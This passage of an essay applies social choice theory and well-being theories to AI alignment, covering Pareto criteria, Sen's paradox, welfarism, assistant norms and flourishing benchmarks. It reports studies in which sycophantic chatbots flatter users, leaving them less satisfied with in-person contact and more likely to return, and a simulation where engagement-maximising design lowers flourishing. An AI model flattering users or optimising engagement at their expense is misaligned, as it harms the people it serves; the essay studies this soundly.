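Leaving the choice to people is most attractive when the frontier is short. Suppose there are 100 outcomes with two scores each, and that the scores are independent of each other. List the outcomes from best to worst on the first score. An outcome is on the frontier only if its second score beats those of all the outcomes above it. The first on the list always qualifies, the second has a chance of 1/2, the third 1/3, and so on, which adds up to about 5 outcomes. The same kind of calculation for more criteria gives these averages:

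| Number of criteria | Outcomes on the frontier, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 14 |
| 4 | 28 |
| 6 | 59 |
| 10 | 94 |

If a machine kept separate scores for the six dimensions of flourishing in the 2026 proposal mentioned earlier, it would rule out only about 41 of 100 outcomes, even for one person. If it also kept several people's scores separate, it would rule out almost none. These figures assume that the scores are independent, which real scores seldom are. Fewer outcomes are on the frontier when dimensions such as health and relationships tend to improve together, and more are when the criteria conflict, as profit and welfare often do.

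Nobody can carefully compare 59 outcomes on six scores, so a machine or its designer will have to shorten the list, and how they do so can decide the result. They could show a handful of typical outcomes, or let people state rough priorities and discard outcomes that fit those priorities badly. Either method brings back some of the judgments that the separate scores were supposed to leave open.

The choice of criteria matters even earlier. As long as there are no ties, adding a criterion never removes an outcome from the frontier and often adds some. In the example of four policies, S is off the frontier only because P dominates it. If S is the cheapest policy, a designer can put it back by adding cost as a fourth criterion. Leaving out a criterion can likewise remove a policy, and the people choosing from the frontier would never know it had been an option.

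Involving the public earlier reduces this problem. *Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) uses data from a Dutch municipality that consulted its residents on energy policy in 2020. Each participant divided 100 points among six options, which policymakers had drawn up with a panel of 45 citizens. The panel gave some residents a say in choosing the options, but participants could not give points to anything that wasn't on the list.

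## The case against a welfare-based Pareto criterion

Residents who divide points among energy policies may care about more than how well anyone will live under them. Some may want the municipality to keep a promise it made to a village, or to leave people free to heat their homes as they like. Several critics think a machine should give such considerations weight of their own. But a rule that does so can recommend an outcome that everybody likes less than some available alternative. Some writers conclude that these considerations must override the Pareto principle, and others that the principle must take priority.

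### Two readers and one book

In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) showed that even very modest individual rights can conflict with unanimity. In his example, two people called Prude and Lewd have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would hate to read it, but would hate even more for Lewd to enjoy it. Lewd would like to read it, but would like even more for Prude to have to read it.

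| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Suppose that each person has the final say over his own reading:

1. If Prude isn't going to read the book, the only open question is whether Lewd does, and Lewd wants to. "Lewd reads it" therefore ranks above "nobody reads it".
2. If Lewd isn't going to read the book, the only open question is whether Prude does, and Prude doesn't want to. "Nobody reads it" therefore ranks above "Prude reads it".
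3. Both prefer "Prude reads it" to "Lewd reads it", so unanimity ranks it higher.

The three rankings form a circle, so whichever outcome a machine selects, another ranks above it. The argument doesn't need interpersonal comparisons or a social welfare function. It assumes that the rule must work whatever preferences people have, and that at least two people each have the final say over one private matter, which could be as trivial as whether to sleep on one's back or belly.

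Sen's result is about ranking outcomes, and people who exercise their rights in turn may avoid the problem. If Prude chooses first and knows that Lewd will read the book if he gets the chance, Prude reads it himself, which both prefer to Lewd's reading it. But if Lewd chooses first, he takes the book, because Prude would leave it unread. In an example by the philosopher Allan Gibbard, the order makes no difference. Alice likes blue houses and Bob likes green ones, but Alice would put up with a red house if Bob had to live in a yellow one, and Bob would put up with a yellow house if Alice had to live in a red one. Their spite puts them in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each does better by painting their own house the colour they like, whatever the other does, so Alice's house ends up blue and Bob's green, although both would prefer hers red and his yellow.

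### Waiving rights and ignoring meddlesome preferences

Gibbard's solution is to let people waive their rights. Prude could agree to read the book if Lewd agreed not to, and both would then consent to the outcome they both prefer. *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare* (Chang 2000) defends this solution on liberal grounds, arguing that rights protect people from unwanted interference and that a rule against two adults trading theirs would itself interfere. Robert Nozick, by contrast, always put rights first and applied the social ranking only to the choices that remained. If Prude and Lewd don't reach an agreement, Nozick's approach leaves them with one outcome when both prefer another.

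Sen objected that Gibbard's rights give way every time they conflict with unanimity. Chang answers that they give way only when the people who hold them care more about something else. Sen also pointed out that Lewd couldn't be sure that Prude would read the book. Chang replies that this makes the trade hard to arrange but doesn't make it undesirable. This distinction matters because a machine might be able to bring about "Prude reads it" without any agreement. Gibbard's argument would not justify that, because it depends on Prude's consent, not just on a correct prediction of what he prefers.

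A further objection to a welfare-based criterion is that people may refuse, on principle, changes that would make them happier. Lewd might refuse the trade because he believes that people should read what they like. Chang says that Lewd then doesn't prefer the trade, all things considered, so his refusal doesn't violate the Pareto principle. But Sen understood utility as happiness, or as a person's own conception of their well-being, and Lewd could be happier with the trade and still refuse it. A machine that measured happiness would count the trade as a Pareto improvement and might push Lewd towards it. Chang thinks that the Pareto principle loses its moral force if a supposed beneficiary would rather forgo the benefit. This is a good reason for a machine not to impose such improvements, but it also means that a higher flourishing score for everyone isn't enough to justify a change.

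Another solution is to ignore preferences about other people's lives, which would also exclude the fanatics' wish for heretics to suffer. If only Prude's and Lewd's preferences about their own reading count, Lewd should read the book and Prude shouldn't, and the conflict disappears. Sen gives a strong reason to look at the sources of people's satisfaction. In his example, two policies produce exactly the same welfare levels. Under one, a government taxes a rich person to help a poor one. Under the other, it lets the poor person torture the rich one, and the poor person's sadistic pleasure raises his welfare as much as the money would have. A rule that considers only welfare levels has to rank the two policies equally.

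Ignoring these preferences also causes problems. A machine that did so would overrule Prude and Lewd even if both had signed the contract. It would also ignore a parent's wish for a sick child to recover. Excluding only malicious preferences would avoid this, but the machine would then have to judge people's motives. Chang combines the two solutions by disregarding motives when everyone prefers the same outcome and excluding racist and malicious preferences when people disagree. Under this rule, an intolerant majority's wish to expel a minority would not prevail, because the minority would object and the majority's dislike of its presence would not count.

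### A bonus for keeping promises

Sen responded to the conflict by denying that the Pareto principle holds universally. Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell instead keep the principle and reject whatever conflicts with it, including much more than rights. They defend welfarism, the view that the ranking of outcomes should depend only on people's welfare, which they call "utility". Sums, maximin and the Nash product are welfarist, unlike the principles that punishment should fit the crime and that rewards should follow merit. In *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2001), they argue that anyone who gives such non-welfarist principles independent weight must sometimes favour an outcome that is worse for everyone.

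Suppose a designer wants a machine to keep its promises for their own sake. The machine scores each outcome as the sum of two people's welfare, plus a bonus of 3 if it has kept its promise.

| Outcome | Person 1 | Person 2 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Promise kept | 10 | 10 | 23 |
| Promise broken | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Promise broken, one extra point for each person | 11 | 11 | 22 |

The machine keeps its promise, although both people would be better off if it broke it and gave them the extra points.

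The general argument has the same steps. If a score depends on anything besides welfare, there must be two outcomes with different scores in which each person is equally well off in both. If we give each person in the lower-scoring outcome a little more of something they all want, such as money, everyone will prefer that outcome to the other. As long as the score changes continuously with the amount of money, a small enough gift will still leave that outcome with the lower score, so the rule ranks the outcome that everyone likes less above it.

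The conflict need not be common or serious. With a bonus of 3, the two people can lose at most 1.5 points each on average before the machine breaks its promise. Kaplow and Shavell, quoted by Chang, accept that the Pareto principle may not directly settle most real policy choices. They argue that it rules out certain criteria altogether, even in cases where nobody proposes to make everyone worse off. A designer who replaced the bonus with an absolute duty to keep promises would make the conflict worse, because everyone could then lose any amount.

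The assumption of continuity is essential. A machine could rank outcomes by total welfare and consider its promises only when two totals are exactly equal. It would never violate unanimity, yet its ranking would not depend only on welfare. This ranking is not continuous. If everyone is equally well off either way, the machine keeps its promise, but it breaks the promise if doing so gives each person even a thousandth of a point more. Woo (2018) calls the original continuity assumption problematic and proves the theorem from a weaker one, meant to prevent small errors from being magnified. Measurement errors are a serious problem for the tie-breaking rule, because no machine could measure welfare precisely enough to recognise an exact tie, so in practice its promises would count for almost nothing.

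### Putting unanimity first

Chang offers a less drastic way to combine the Pareto principle with other values. He argues that any plausible theory of fairness has several principles and needs rules for which take priority. Such a theory could put the Pareto principle first. Fairness would then matter only when people's preferences conflict, and nobody could accuse the theory of making everyone worse off.

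The simplest version of this idea runs into trouble. Suppose that the machine has made a promise to Person 1 and has three options:

| Option | Promise | Person 1 | Person 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | Kept | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| E | Broken | 11 | 11 | 22 |
| F | Kept | 12 | 5 | 17 |

The machine follows unanimous preferences where it can. Otherwise it ranks keeping the promise above breaking it, and it ranks two ways of keeping the promise by total welfare. This creates another circle, because E beats D when both people prefer it, F beats E by keeping the promise, and D beats F on total welfare.

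The machine could avoid the circle by first finding the best way to keep its promise, and choosing something else only if everyone gains. With all three options available, the best way to keep the promise is D. Both people prefer E to D, so the machine chooses E. But if D is impossible, the best way to keep the promise is F, and the machine chooses F because Person 1 would be worse off with E. Its choice between E and F therefore depends on whether it could have chosen D.

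This breaks a condition called independence, which requires the ranking of two options to depend only on information about those two. Chang constructs social welfare functions that rank all options without cycles and always respect unanimity, but they violate independence and continuity. In *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), he concludes that Kaplow and Shavell's argument applies only to theories that satisfy these conditions. He thinks the conditions are too strict because they rule out rights that people can waive. The example supports him, since Person 1 has a reason to release the machine from its promise when keeping it would lead to D, but not when keeping it would lead to F.

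In a different reply, Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Chang (2003) accept the theorem for a single society whose members have fixed preferences. But social choice theorists usually define welfarism more strictly, requiring the same formula for every possible set of preferences. Suppose a machine maximises total welfare in one country but the welfare of the worst-off person (maximin) in another, because the second country's constitution guarantees a minimum standard of living. A fact other than welfare determines which formula the machine uses, yet it doesn't, in either country, choose an outcome that everyone likes less than another. Ruling out such a machine takes further assumptions, such as transitivity (if X ranks above Y and Y above Z, X ranks above Z) and independence.

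Kaplow and Shavell accepted this point in 2004 but considered it irrelevant, because the people they were criticising want promises, merit or just punishment to influence decisions within a society, not merely to determine which welfare formula it uses. That seems true of anyone who wants a machine to keep its word. Kaplow and Shavell also find the further assumptions compelling. *Conundrums for nonconsequentialists* (Weymark 2017) compares several theorems that show conflicts between unanimity and principles of this kind, so refuting one proof wouldn't remove the problem.

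A designer who wants a machine to keep promises for their own sake therefore has to decide what it should do when everyone affected would prefer it to break one. Keeping the promise would leave them all worse off, but breaking it would mean that promises bind the machine only until the people affected release it. That seems a reasonable account of most promises, since the person who received the promise is usually among those who would gain if it were broken. It works less well for a promise to someone who has died, or for the principle that punishment should fit the crime, because no living person has the standing to waive either.

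The designer could also value promises only as a means to welfare, because people who can't rely on a machine will be worse off. Kaplow and Shavell have no objection to that, since the score would still depend only on welfare. This approach could even justify a fairly rigid rule, because a machine that breaks promises whenever it predicts a gain for everyone will sometimes predict wrongly. But the machine would have no reason to keep a promise when it was certain that breaking it would benefit everyone.

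### How a result comes about

Tasioulas, who directs the Institute for Ethics in AI at Oxford, objects to choosing a measure and optimising it at all. He mainly criticises the view, which he attributes to Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, that the right action is the one that best satisfies human preferences. He objects that people's preferences may be prejudiced, misinformed or adapted to oppression, and that adding them up could justify feeding a few Christians to the lions if enough Romans enjoyed watching.

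The last objection applies to adding up welfare, but not to a rule that permits only Pareto improvements, because such a rule would never send anybody to the lions. However, if the games were already taking place, the rule would not end them, because the spectators would lose their entertainment. A society with the games could even be Pareto-optimal. The Pareto criterion avoids recommending the worst violations of rights, but it gives no weight to rights themselves.

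One of the three features of the "humanistic" ethics Tasioulas proposes is pluralism about values. A good life includes achievement, understanding, friendship and play, while morality includes justice, fairness and charity. These goods are incommensurable, meaning there may be no common scale that settles every conflict between them. Teaching may be a better career than surgery for a particular person without being the best of all careers. Tasioulas applies the point to bail decisions, which some advocates of algorithms treat as predictions of who will abscond or reoffend. A judge may also consider the gravity of the charge and the effect of detention on the defendant's dependents. If several ways of balancing these considerations are reasonable, some of the variation between judges that an algorithm would eliminate isn't error.

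This is compatible with a Pareto frontier of separate values, from which people make the final choice. Tasioulas adds that the choice should be left to them because people express and develop their characters by choosing between reasonable alternatives. A machine that picked an alternative at random would deprive them of this opportunity, even if the result was no worse.

He also argues that how a decision is made can matter in itself. Patients may not care whether a person or a machine diagnoses their cancer, as long as the diagnosis is accurate. Criminal sentencing is different, even if a robot judge would be less biased than a human one. A defendant should be able to understand the reasons for the sentence, and the judge should be a fellow citizen who can be held accountable.

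Kaplow and Shavell's theorem implies that this position can require making everyone worse off. Suppose that robot judges would pass the same sentences for less money, and that the savings would leave every citizen, including defendants, slightly better off. Insisting on human judges would then make everyone worse off. Tasioulas could reply that being judged by a fellow citizen is part of a defendant's own good, so defendants would lose something under robot judges. But if a designer answered every objection this way, the criterion would lose its content, because "nobody is worse off" would mean only that nobody has lost anything that anyone thinks valuable.

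The reply is more convincing for the third feature, participation. Tasioulas rejects theories on which a government could give people a good life by putting a happiness drug in the water supply. In his view, well-being depends on successfully engaging in worthwhile activities, and for many people work is one of the most important. If AI takes over someone's job and a basic income replaces the wages, the person may still be worse off unless they find something equally fulfilling to do. This changes what counts as a Pareto improvement but keeps the criterion. Political participation is harder to fit into the criterion, because Tasioulas values it partly as a recognition of citizens' equal status. A machine that predicted how everyone would vote and carried out the result might produce the same policy as an election, but the citizens would not have governed themselves.

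### Norms for an assistant

Developers concerned with procedure need an alternative to training machines to produce the best outcomes. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes that an AI system should follow standards suited to its social role, and that the people it affects should agree on those standards. For example, a self-driving car should obey the rules of the road, and an assistant should behave as a good assistant would.

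Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reject aggregated preferences as the goal for several reasons. When developers ask people to compare two chatbot answers, people usually judge which one better meets a standard, such as helpfulness or harmlessness, rather than which one would improve anyone's welfare. A person's welfare also differs from what they would favour all things considered. Most users might say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted stories, but still think it wrong to offer one. Adding up such answers can also harm minorities, if most of the people who judge a model's outputs don't notice insults aimed at a particular group. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest giving more influence to those whom the harm affects most, or in some cases giving all the weight to whoever objects most strongly.

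Their other reasons are practical. A single system that optimised everyone's preferences would face the problems of central planning, such as gathering enormous amounts of information and computing a plan from it. It would also concentrate power, and no developer with a realistic chance of building it would have an incentive to make it impartial. These are serious objections to a central planner, but they count much less against using the Pareto criterion to compare a few policies, which requires neither a planner nor a complete ranking.

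An assistant that follows the norms of its role does not treat everyone impartially. If a well-off tenant asks it to negotiate a lower rent with a landlord who needs the money more, an assistant that maximised total welfare would have to let the landlord win. A good assistant in Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' sense works for the tenant but avoids harming other people. It might try to change the mind of an angry user who wants to hurt somebody, and it might refuse if asked to cause harm directly. When the user faces a hard choice between very different options, it helps them understand the choice without claiming to know which option is best.

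Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that some existing training methods already aim at norms, though developers describe them as learning human preferences. One of their examples is constitutional AI, in which developers write down principles and train a model to follow them. Such principles can limit what a model does to third parties without assigning any weight to those people's welfare, so developers can write them without a social welfare function. But the principles can conflict. A model that must be both helpful and harmless still has to decide how much risk to a stranger is acceptable for the sake of a user, and a rule for that decision is at least partly a rule for trading one person's interests against another's.

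### Whether agreement brings the Pareto test back

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want those affected by an AI system to negotiate its norms. In the copyrighted stories example, suppose 1,000 users would each gain 1 point of welfare from the model and ten authors would each lose 20. The total gain of 1,000 exceeds the total loss of 200, so a rule that maximises the sum allows the copying. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that authors could have a veto. If the authors can also sell their permission, each user might pay a fee worth 0.3 points, which gives each author 30. Each user is then 0.7 points better off than without the model, and each author is 10 points better off. The veto has turned a change with losers into a Pareto improvement, as Gibbard's waivable rights did for Prude and Lewd.

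Whether agreement always leads back to the Pareto criterion depends on what makes an agreement fair. On one of two accounts described by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, it may be enough that everyone benefits compared with a fair starting position. Every acceptable agreement is then a Pareto improvement on that position, so someone still has to choose the starting position, and a spiteful person can still veto anything that helps a neighbour.

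Zhi-Xuan and colleagues lean towards the other account, which they associate with Rawls and Scanlon. It requires norms that a developer could justify to each person on grounds that nobody could reasonably reject. They note that people can regard an agreement as fair even when mutual benefit isn't possible, for example if it compensates someone for a harm. On this account, the spiteful person has no veto, because disliking other people's happiness isn't a reasonable ground for rejecting a norm. A thief who ends up worse off because he has to return stolen property has no veto either.

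But a weaker form of unanimity still applies here, to general norms rather than to each outcome separately. If everyone would live better under one norm than under another, each person has a reason to reject the worse norm, and it is hard to see who could reasonably insist on it. For example, everyone might reasonably want assistants that never lie, because nobody could rely on them otherwise. A particular lie might still leave everybody better off, and an assistant that followed the norm would tell the truth anyway. Kaplow and Shavell's conflict therefore still arises in individual cases, but the assistant can cite a norm that was in everyone's interest.

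This defence works only if people can agree on the norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that where people can't agree, little may be lost if each party can run its own system without affecting the others much. When the effects on others are large, they hope that people will at least negotiate minimum safety standards. They also suggest that developers could use norms to which people would hypothetically agree, which would make actual negotiations easier and less frequent. But the developer would then have to decide how much bargaining power each person has in the imagined negotiation, and this choice could greatly change the resulting norms. For example, if the authors start with a veto, users pay for the stories, but if the users start with a right to copy, the authors have to pay them to stop, which at these numbers would cost the authors more than they lose from the copying.

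## What should be measured: happiness, preferences, capabilities or flourishing

In the copyrighted stories example, each user gained 1 point of welfare and each author lost 20, but the example didn't define a point. The definition matters for the Pareto criterion because a change can make everybody better off on one measure and worse off on another. Suppose a city is deciding whether to offer a companion chatbot to two lonely residents, Dora and Emil. The table shows, on a scale from 0 to 10, how happy each would say they were and how good their close relationships would be.

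| Option | Dora's happiness | Emil's happiness | Dora's relationships | Emil's relationships |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All-day companion | 8 | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Companion that arranges meetings with neighbours | 7 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| No companion | 5 | 6 | 5 | 4 |

If the city measures reported happiness, the all-day companion is the only Pareto-optimal option. If it measures relationships, both residents do worse with that companion than with either alternative, and only the companion that arranges meetings is Pareto-optimal. Dora's and Emil's interests don't conflict on either measure, so the choice of measure alone determines which option is Pareto-optimal.

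These numbers are invented, but *Optimising for Flourishing* describes a 2026 experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues with a similar pattern. For three weeks, participants used chatbots that varied in sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree. Those with the more sycophantic chatbots ended up less satisfied with in-person interaction and more likely to return to the chatbot. A developer who took return visits as a sign of benefit would therefore have picked the more sycophantic version.

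### Happiness and preferences

*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) sorts theories of the good life into four families, based on happiness, satisfied desires, a list of goods, and the excellent use of human capacities. One argument for hedonism, the happiness view, is that it is hard to see how something could be good for a person if it never affected how their life felt. Hedonism also covers infants and others who can't state their preferences, and it doesn't require anyone to weigh health against friendship, since both matter only through the happiness they bring.

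The best-known objection to hedonism is Nozick's experience machine (1974), which would give you any experience you wanted, such as writing a great novel, while you floated in a tank. Many people would refuse to plug in for life, apparently because they want to write the novel and not just feel as if they had. Hedonists can reply that the refusal reflects attachment to the life one already has, since someone who learned that their present life was simulated might also refuse to leave it. This reply weakens the objection, but it doesn't explain why people mind so much about having been deceived by a friend, even when the friendship felt real throughout.

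According to preference theories, a life goes well when the person living it gets what they want. This allows a hermit and a politician to have very different good lives, and it takes into account that each knows more about their own life than a planner does. It is also convenient for engineers, who can treat choices as evidence of preferences. In *Machine Love*, Lehman (2023) objects that if every choice reveals what a person truly wants, addiction is impossible by definition. Laukkonen and colleagues add that users might prefer flattery to truth, or a quick answer to real understanding.

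Defenders of preferences usually respond by counting only informed and considered ones. But people also adjust their wishes to what they can get, and information doesn't remove these adaptive preferences. If a girl's family won't let her go to school, for example, she may stop wanting to go. If only preferences count, keeping her at home then does her no harm. Telling her where schooling could lead may not revive the wish, because she gave it up when she lost hope of going. A designer could ask what she would want if she had grown up with the choice, but her actual preferences don't settle that, so the designer would have to rely on some view of what is good for girls in her position.

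### What people are able to do and be

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum avoid relying on contentment or desire by asking what people are able to do and be. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, adapt this capability approach to AI. They write what a person achieves as

b = f(x; s, c)

where x is the person's resources, c their personal characteristics, s the social conditions around them, and f the way they use what they have. The result b is a list of "functionings", such as reading or being well fed. An older woman who wants to read needs books, but also eyesight, literacy, and a society with libraries that she may enter. Giving the same books to everyone would therefore leave some people unable to read.

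A person's freedom is the set of all the functionings they could choose. London and Heidari hold that everyone is entitled to at least one option that meets a minimum on every basic capability. They take their list of basic capabilities from Nussbaum, whose ten include bodily health, affiliation, play and control over one's environment. Looking at options as well as achievements helps distinguish between people whose lives otherwise look alike. For example, someone who loves her job may work the same long hours as someone who can't afford to stop, but only the first could choose to rest.

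Above the minimum, London and Heidari apply Sen's dominance reasoning to the goals of a single life. Suppose Farid cares about his career and his family, and could have lives rated (8, 3), (5, 6) or (4, 5) on career and family respectively. The life rated (5, 6) dominates (4, 5), but neither (8, 3) nor (5, 6) dominates the other. An AI system may remove (8, 3) or (5, 6) only if it leaves him another life that is at least as good on both counts. Replacing (8, 3) with (7, 9) would break the rule because his career rating would fall, even though Farid might welcome the change. The rule protects him from having someone else trade away part of what he values, but it blocks many changes he would welcome unless the system lets him decide.

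Capabilities are difficult to measure because there is little record of the options people have but don't take. More options don't guarantee a better life, either. The all-day companion gives Dora something new to do without forbidding anything, yet after a year of using it she may find it harder to make friends. London and Heidari acknowledge that their model covers a person's situation at the time of the interaction, but not how choices and capabilities shape each other over a whole life. They offer the model as a common vocabulary for engineers and ethicists, and say they don't currently intend anyone to automate compliance with their criteria.

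### Lists of goods and Aristotle's view

Objective list theories hold that some things are good for a person whether or not they want or enjoy them. A typical list includes close relationships, autonomy, accomplishment and understanding. Such a list explains what the experience machine leaves out and what the girl loses by staying at home. Aristotle's view also explains what the goods have in common. On his view, flourishing, or *eudaimonia*, consists in using characteristically human capacities well over a lifetime, which takes virtues such as courage and practical wisdom. A person can't do this by passively receiving good things, so people might not flourish if a machine did everything for them, even if it supplied them well.

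The main objection is that a list can include goods that a person doesn't care about. If Emil takes no pleasure in company and on reflection doesn't want any, it seems odd to insist that more of it would improve his life. Somebody also has to write the list, and people disagree about whether religious faith, for example, belongs on it. Aristotelians can appeal to human nature to settle such disputes, but people disagree about human nature too.

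Laukkonen and colleagues would not choose between the four families. They point out that the goods support one another, as when good character helps someone reach meaningful goals, which then bring satisfaction and happiness. This is a sensible reason to collect several kinds of evidence, but it doesn't help the city with its chatbots, because the goods don't support one another there.

### How surveys measure flourishing

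Tyler VanderWeele, who directs the Human Flourishing Program at Harvard, found a way to measure flourishing without first settling the theory. In 2017 he proposed five domains that nearly everyone wants to do well in and that people value for their own sake. A sixth, financial and material stability, is a means of sustaining the others. Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing*, list what the questions cover:

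| Domain | What people rate |
|---|---|
| Happiness and life satisfaction | Satisfaction with life as a whole; how happy they usually feel |
| Physical and mental health | Their physical health; their mental health |
| Meaning and purpose | Whether what they do is worthwhile; whether they understand their purpose in life |
| Character and virtue | Whether they act to promote good in all circumstances; whether they can give up some happiness now for more later |
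| Close social relationships | Contentment with their friendships and relationships; whether these are as satisfying as they would like |
| Financial and material stability | Worry about monthly living expenses; worry about safety, food or housing |

People answer each question on a scale from 0 to 10. The questions cover more than happiness, but they still record people's opinions of their own lives. A conceited man could rate his own character 10, and the girl who no longer hopes to go to school might give a high score for understanding her purpose.

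The largest project using this approach is the Global Flourishing Study, which follows about 200,000 people in 22 countries. Harvard, Baylor University, the polling company Gallup and the Center for Open Science run it at a cost of $43.4 million. On average across the countries, ratings of happiness and life satisfaction are highest among older people, married people, retired people, those with more education, and those who attend religious services more than once a week. Adults who regularly attended services as children also report higher well-being. These are associations, and happier people may be more likely to marry or join a congregation. Following the same people for years helps researchers see which came first, though it can't rule out every other explanation.

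*Optimising for Flourishing* cites the study as evidence that people in nearly every culture it covers value the six domains. That supports the choice of domains, but it doesn't show that a 7 in one country means the same as a 7 in another. Some languages may have no exact equivalent for "purpose", and people who consider it boastful to claim a perfect life may answer 7 where others would answer 9. A Pareto test is less vulnerable to this than a sum because it compares each person only with themselves, but it still requires that person to use the scale consistently. Someone who rates their health at 5 after an accident and 7 a year later may have recovered, or may have lowered their standard for good health.

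### Weights within one life

The example of Ann and Bob showed that whether a change is a Pareto improvement can depend on how the parts of a life are combined. A plain average, the simplest way to combine domain scores, gives each domain the same weight. Suppose a change at work raises Gita's and Hana's scores for meaning by 2 and lowers their scores for relationships by 1. With equal weights, both women gain, so the change is a Pareto improvement. But if Hana cares three times as much about relationships as about meaning, she loses by her own values. Using each person's own weights would correct this, but the two women's totals would no longer measure the same thing, which is a problem for anyone who wants to compare or add them.

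The formula for combining scores matters as well as the weights. Suppose a person scores 6 in all six domains, and an AI system raises five of the scores to 7 while relationships fall to 2. The average rises from 6 to 6.17, but the geometric mean, which multiplies the six scores and takes the sixth root, falls to 5.68. If relationships had fallen only to 3, the geometric mean would also have risen, to 6.08. Low scores reduce the geometric mean more than the average, but gains in other domains can still offset them unless a score reaches zero.

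A designer who thinks that nothing can make up for losing one's friends could set a minimum for each domain instead. With a minimum of 4, both changes fail. But a minimum doesn't protect scores that stay above it. A fall from 9 to 4.1 would be acceptable if the other scores rose enough, but no improvement elsewhere could justify a fall from 4.1 to 3.9.

### A formula for everyone's flourishing

*Optimising for Flourishing*, published in August 2026, gives formulas for the two steps mentioned earlier, scoring each person and then combining the scores. Two of its three authors belong to VanderWeele's programme. Its six dimensions are physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being, and its formula for the flourishing of a whole population is

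F = Σ ωᵢFᵢ

where Fᵢ is the flourishing of person i and ωᵢ is that person's weight. The paper then expands F into a weighted sum of the six dimensions and reuses the letter ω for their weights. If each person's flourishing is itself a weighted sum, a designer needs two separate sets of weights:

F = Σ aᵢ (b₁dᵢ₁ + b₂dᵢ₂ + … + b₆dᵢ₆)

Here dᵢ₁ to dᵢ₆ are person i's scores on the six dimensions, the a's determine how much each person counts, and the b's determine how much each dimension counts. The paper describes the b's as society's preferences, so Hana would have to accept the same b's as Gita.

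Because good scores can offset bad ones in a sum, the paper adds safeguards. An organisation should normally expand its use of an AI system only if total flourishing rises relative to the resources spent, no dimension falls below an agreed threshold, and no affected group suffers an unacceptable loss. The result should also hold under other reasonable weights, and no feasible alternative should do better. In a hypothetical example, a company introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs. Output rises by 15% and errors fall by 12%, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning. The company would have to redesign the system before expanding it.

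Nobody has tested the proposal in a field trial or calibrated its weights, as the paper acknowledges. Its measure of success, called Return on Flourishing, is the change in F divided by the resources invested. This ratio can favour small projects. One that raised F by 1 for $1 million would have twice the return of one that raised it by 50 for $100 million. The paper proposes that AI systems maximise a weighted sum of F and conventional goals such as profit, but it also warns against treating flourishing as a single number to maximise regardless of rights and serious harms. The safeguards are part of a procedure for human decision-makers and are missing from the proposed objective function.

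### Scoring the answers of AI models

Developers can test AI models on the Flourishing AI Benchmark, which Hilliard and colleagues introduced in 2025. It covers VanderWeele's six domains and adds a seventh, faith and spirituality. VanderWeele regarded religious community as a pathway to flourishing, not as one of its main components. Gloo, the company behind the benchmark, describes itself in *New Flourishing AI Benchmark Measures Performance of Top LLMs* as a technology platform for the "faith ecosystem".

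The benchmark has 1,229 questions. More than three quarters have a fixed correct answer, and many of these come from existing exams in subjects such as nutrition, personal finance and philosophy. The rest ask for advice in realistic situations. Language models acting as experts judge this advice by answering 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a response is actionable. Each "yes" adds or subtracts points, and a response loses 100 points for harmful advice, which guarantees a final score of 0. The judges for other dimensions also score a response if they rate it as relevant to their dimension, so the relationships judge might score advice on retirement savings that recommends talking to one's family.

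Each dimension's score is the geometric mean of three numbers: the share of correct answers, the average score for advice on that dimension, and the average score that the dimension's judge gave to advice on other dimensions. The overall score is the geometric mean of the seven dimensions. The best of the 28 models in the 2025 paper, OpenAI's o3, scored 72 overall, with 43 for faith and between 66 and 88 for everything else. A plain average would have given it 73, and a geometric mean without faith would have given it 78. The choice of dimensions therefore affected o3's score more than the use of a geometric mean, which Hilliard and colleagues chose to prevent strong dimensions from masking weak ones.

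By June 2026 the top scores had reached 83 to 84, according to Gloo's *FAI Insights Report* (2026), which covers 36 models. These are still below 90, the somewhat arbitrary threshold that Hilliard and colleagues set for strong support of flourishing. The rise is hard to interpret. The average faith score went from 35 in the 2025 paper to 79 in December 2025 and 80 in June, and the June report doesn't explain the jump. Of the five models that Gloo tested in both December and June, three kept the same overall score and two lost 4 points. One of those two, GPT-5.1, fell from 83% to 37% on the character questions with fixed answers, so that drop can't be due to the judges. The judges may also have changed, since they are OpenAI models that OpenAI can update.

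Gloo also scores the models against a Christian view of flourishing, and all of them score lower. GPT OSS 120B falls from 84 to 70 and GPT-5 Mini from 82 to 78, so GPT OSS 120B goes from two points ahead to eight points behind. A buyer who wanted the model that best supports flourishing would have to decide whose account of flourishing to use. Under either account, the benchmark scores only a model's answers and doesn't measure how they affect the people who read them. A model could score well for its advice about friendship even if someone spent every evening asking for that advice instead of seeing friends.

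### When the measure becomes the goal

Lehman built a small simulation to show how a system can keep people busy while their lives get worse. A simulated person moves around a grid trying to meet five needs taken from the psychologist Abraham Maslow: bodily needs, safety, belonging, esteem and self-actualisation. Each place on the grid has a level of attractiveness and a rate at which it satisfies a need. The person always pursues the most basic unmet need, goes to the most attractive nearby place that serves it, and stays until the need is satisfied or a more basic one becomes urgent. Satisfaction then wears off. Lehman measures flourishing as the average number of needs met.

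In a supportive grid, the most attractive places also satisfy needs fastest. Lehman compared this with a grid containing extra places that looked very attractive to someone in need of belonging but satisfied that need slowly, as a social media feed might. The simulated person spent more time at such places and met fewer needs overall. In another experiment, an algorithm redesigned the supportive grid to maximise engagement. Engagement and flourishing rose together at first, but flourishing fell when the algorithm increased engagement further by adding many attractive places that barely satisfied any needs. When the algorithm maximised flourishing instead, engagement also rose.

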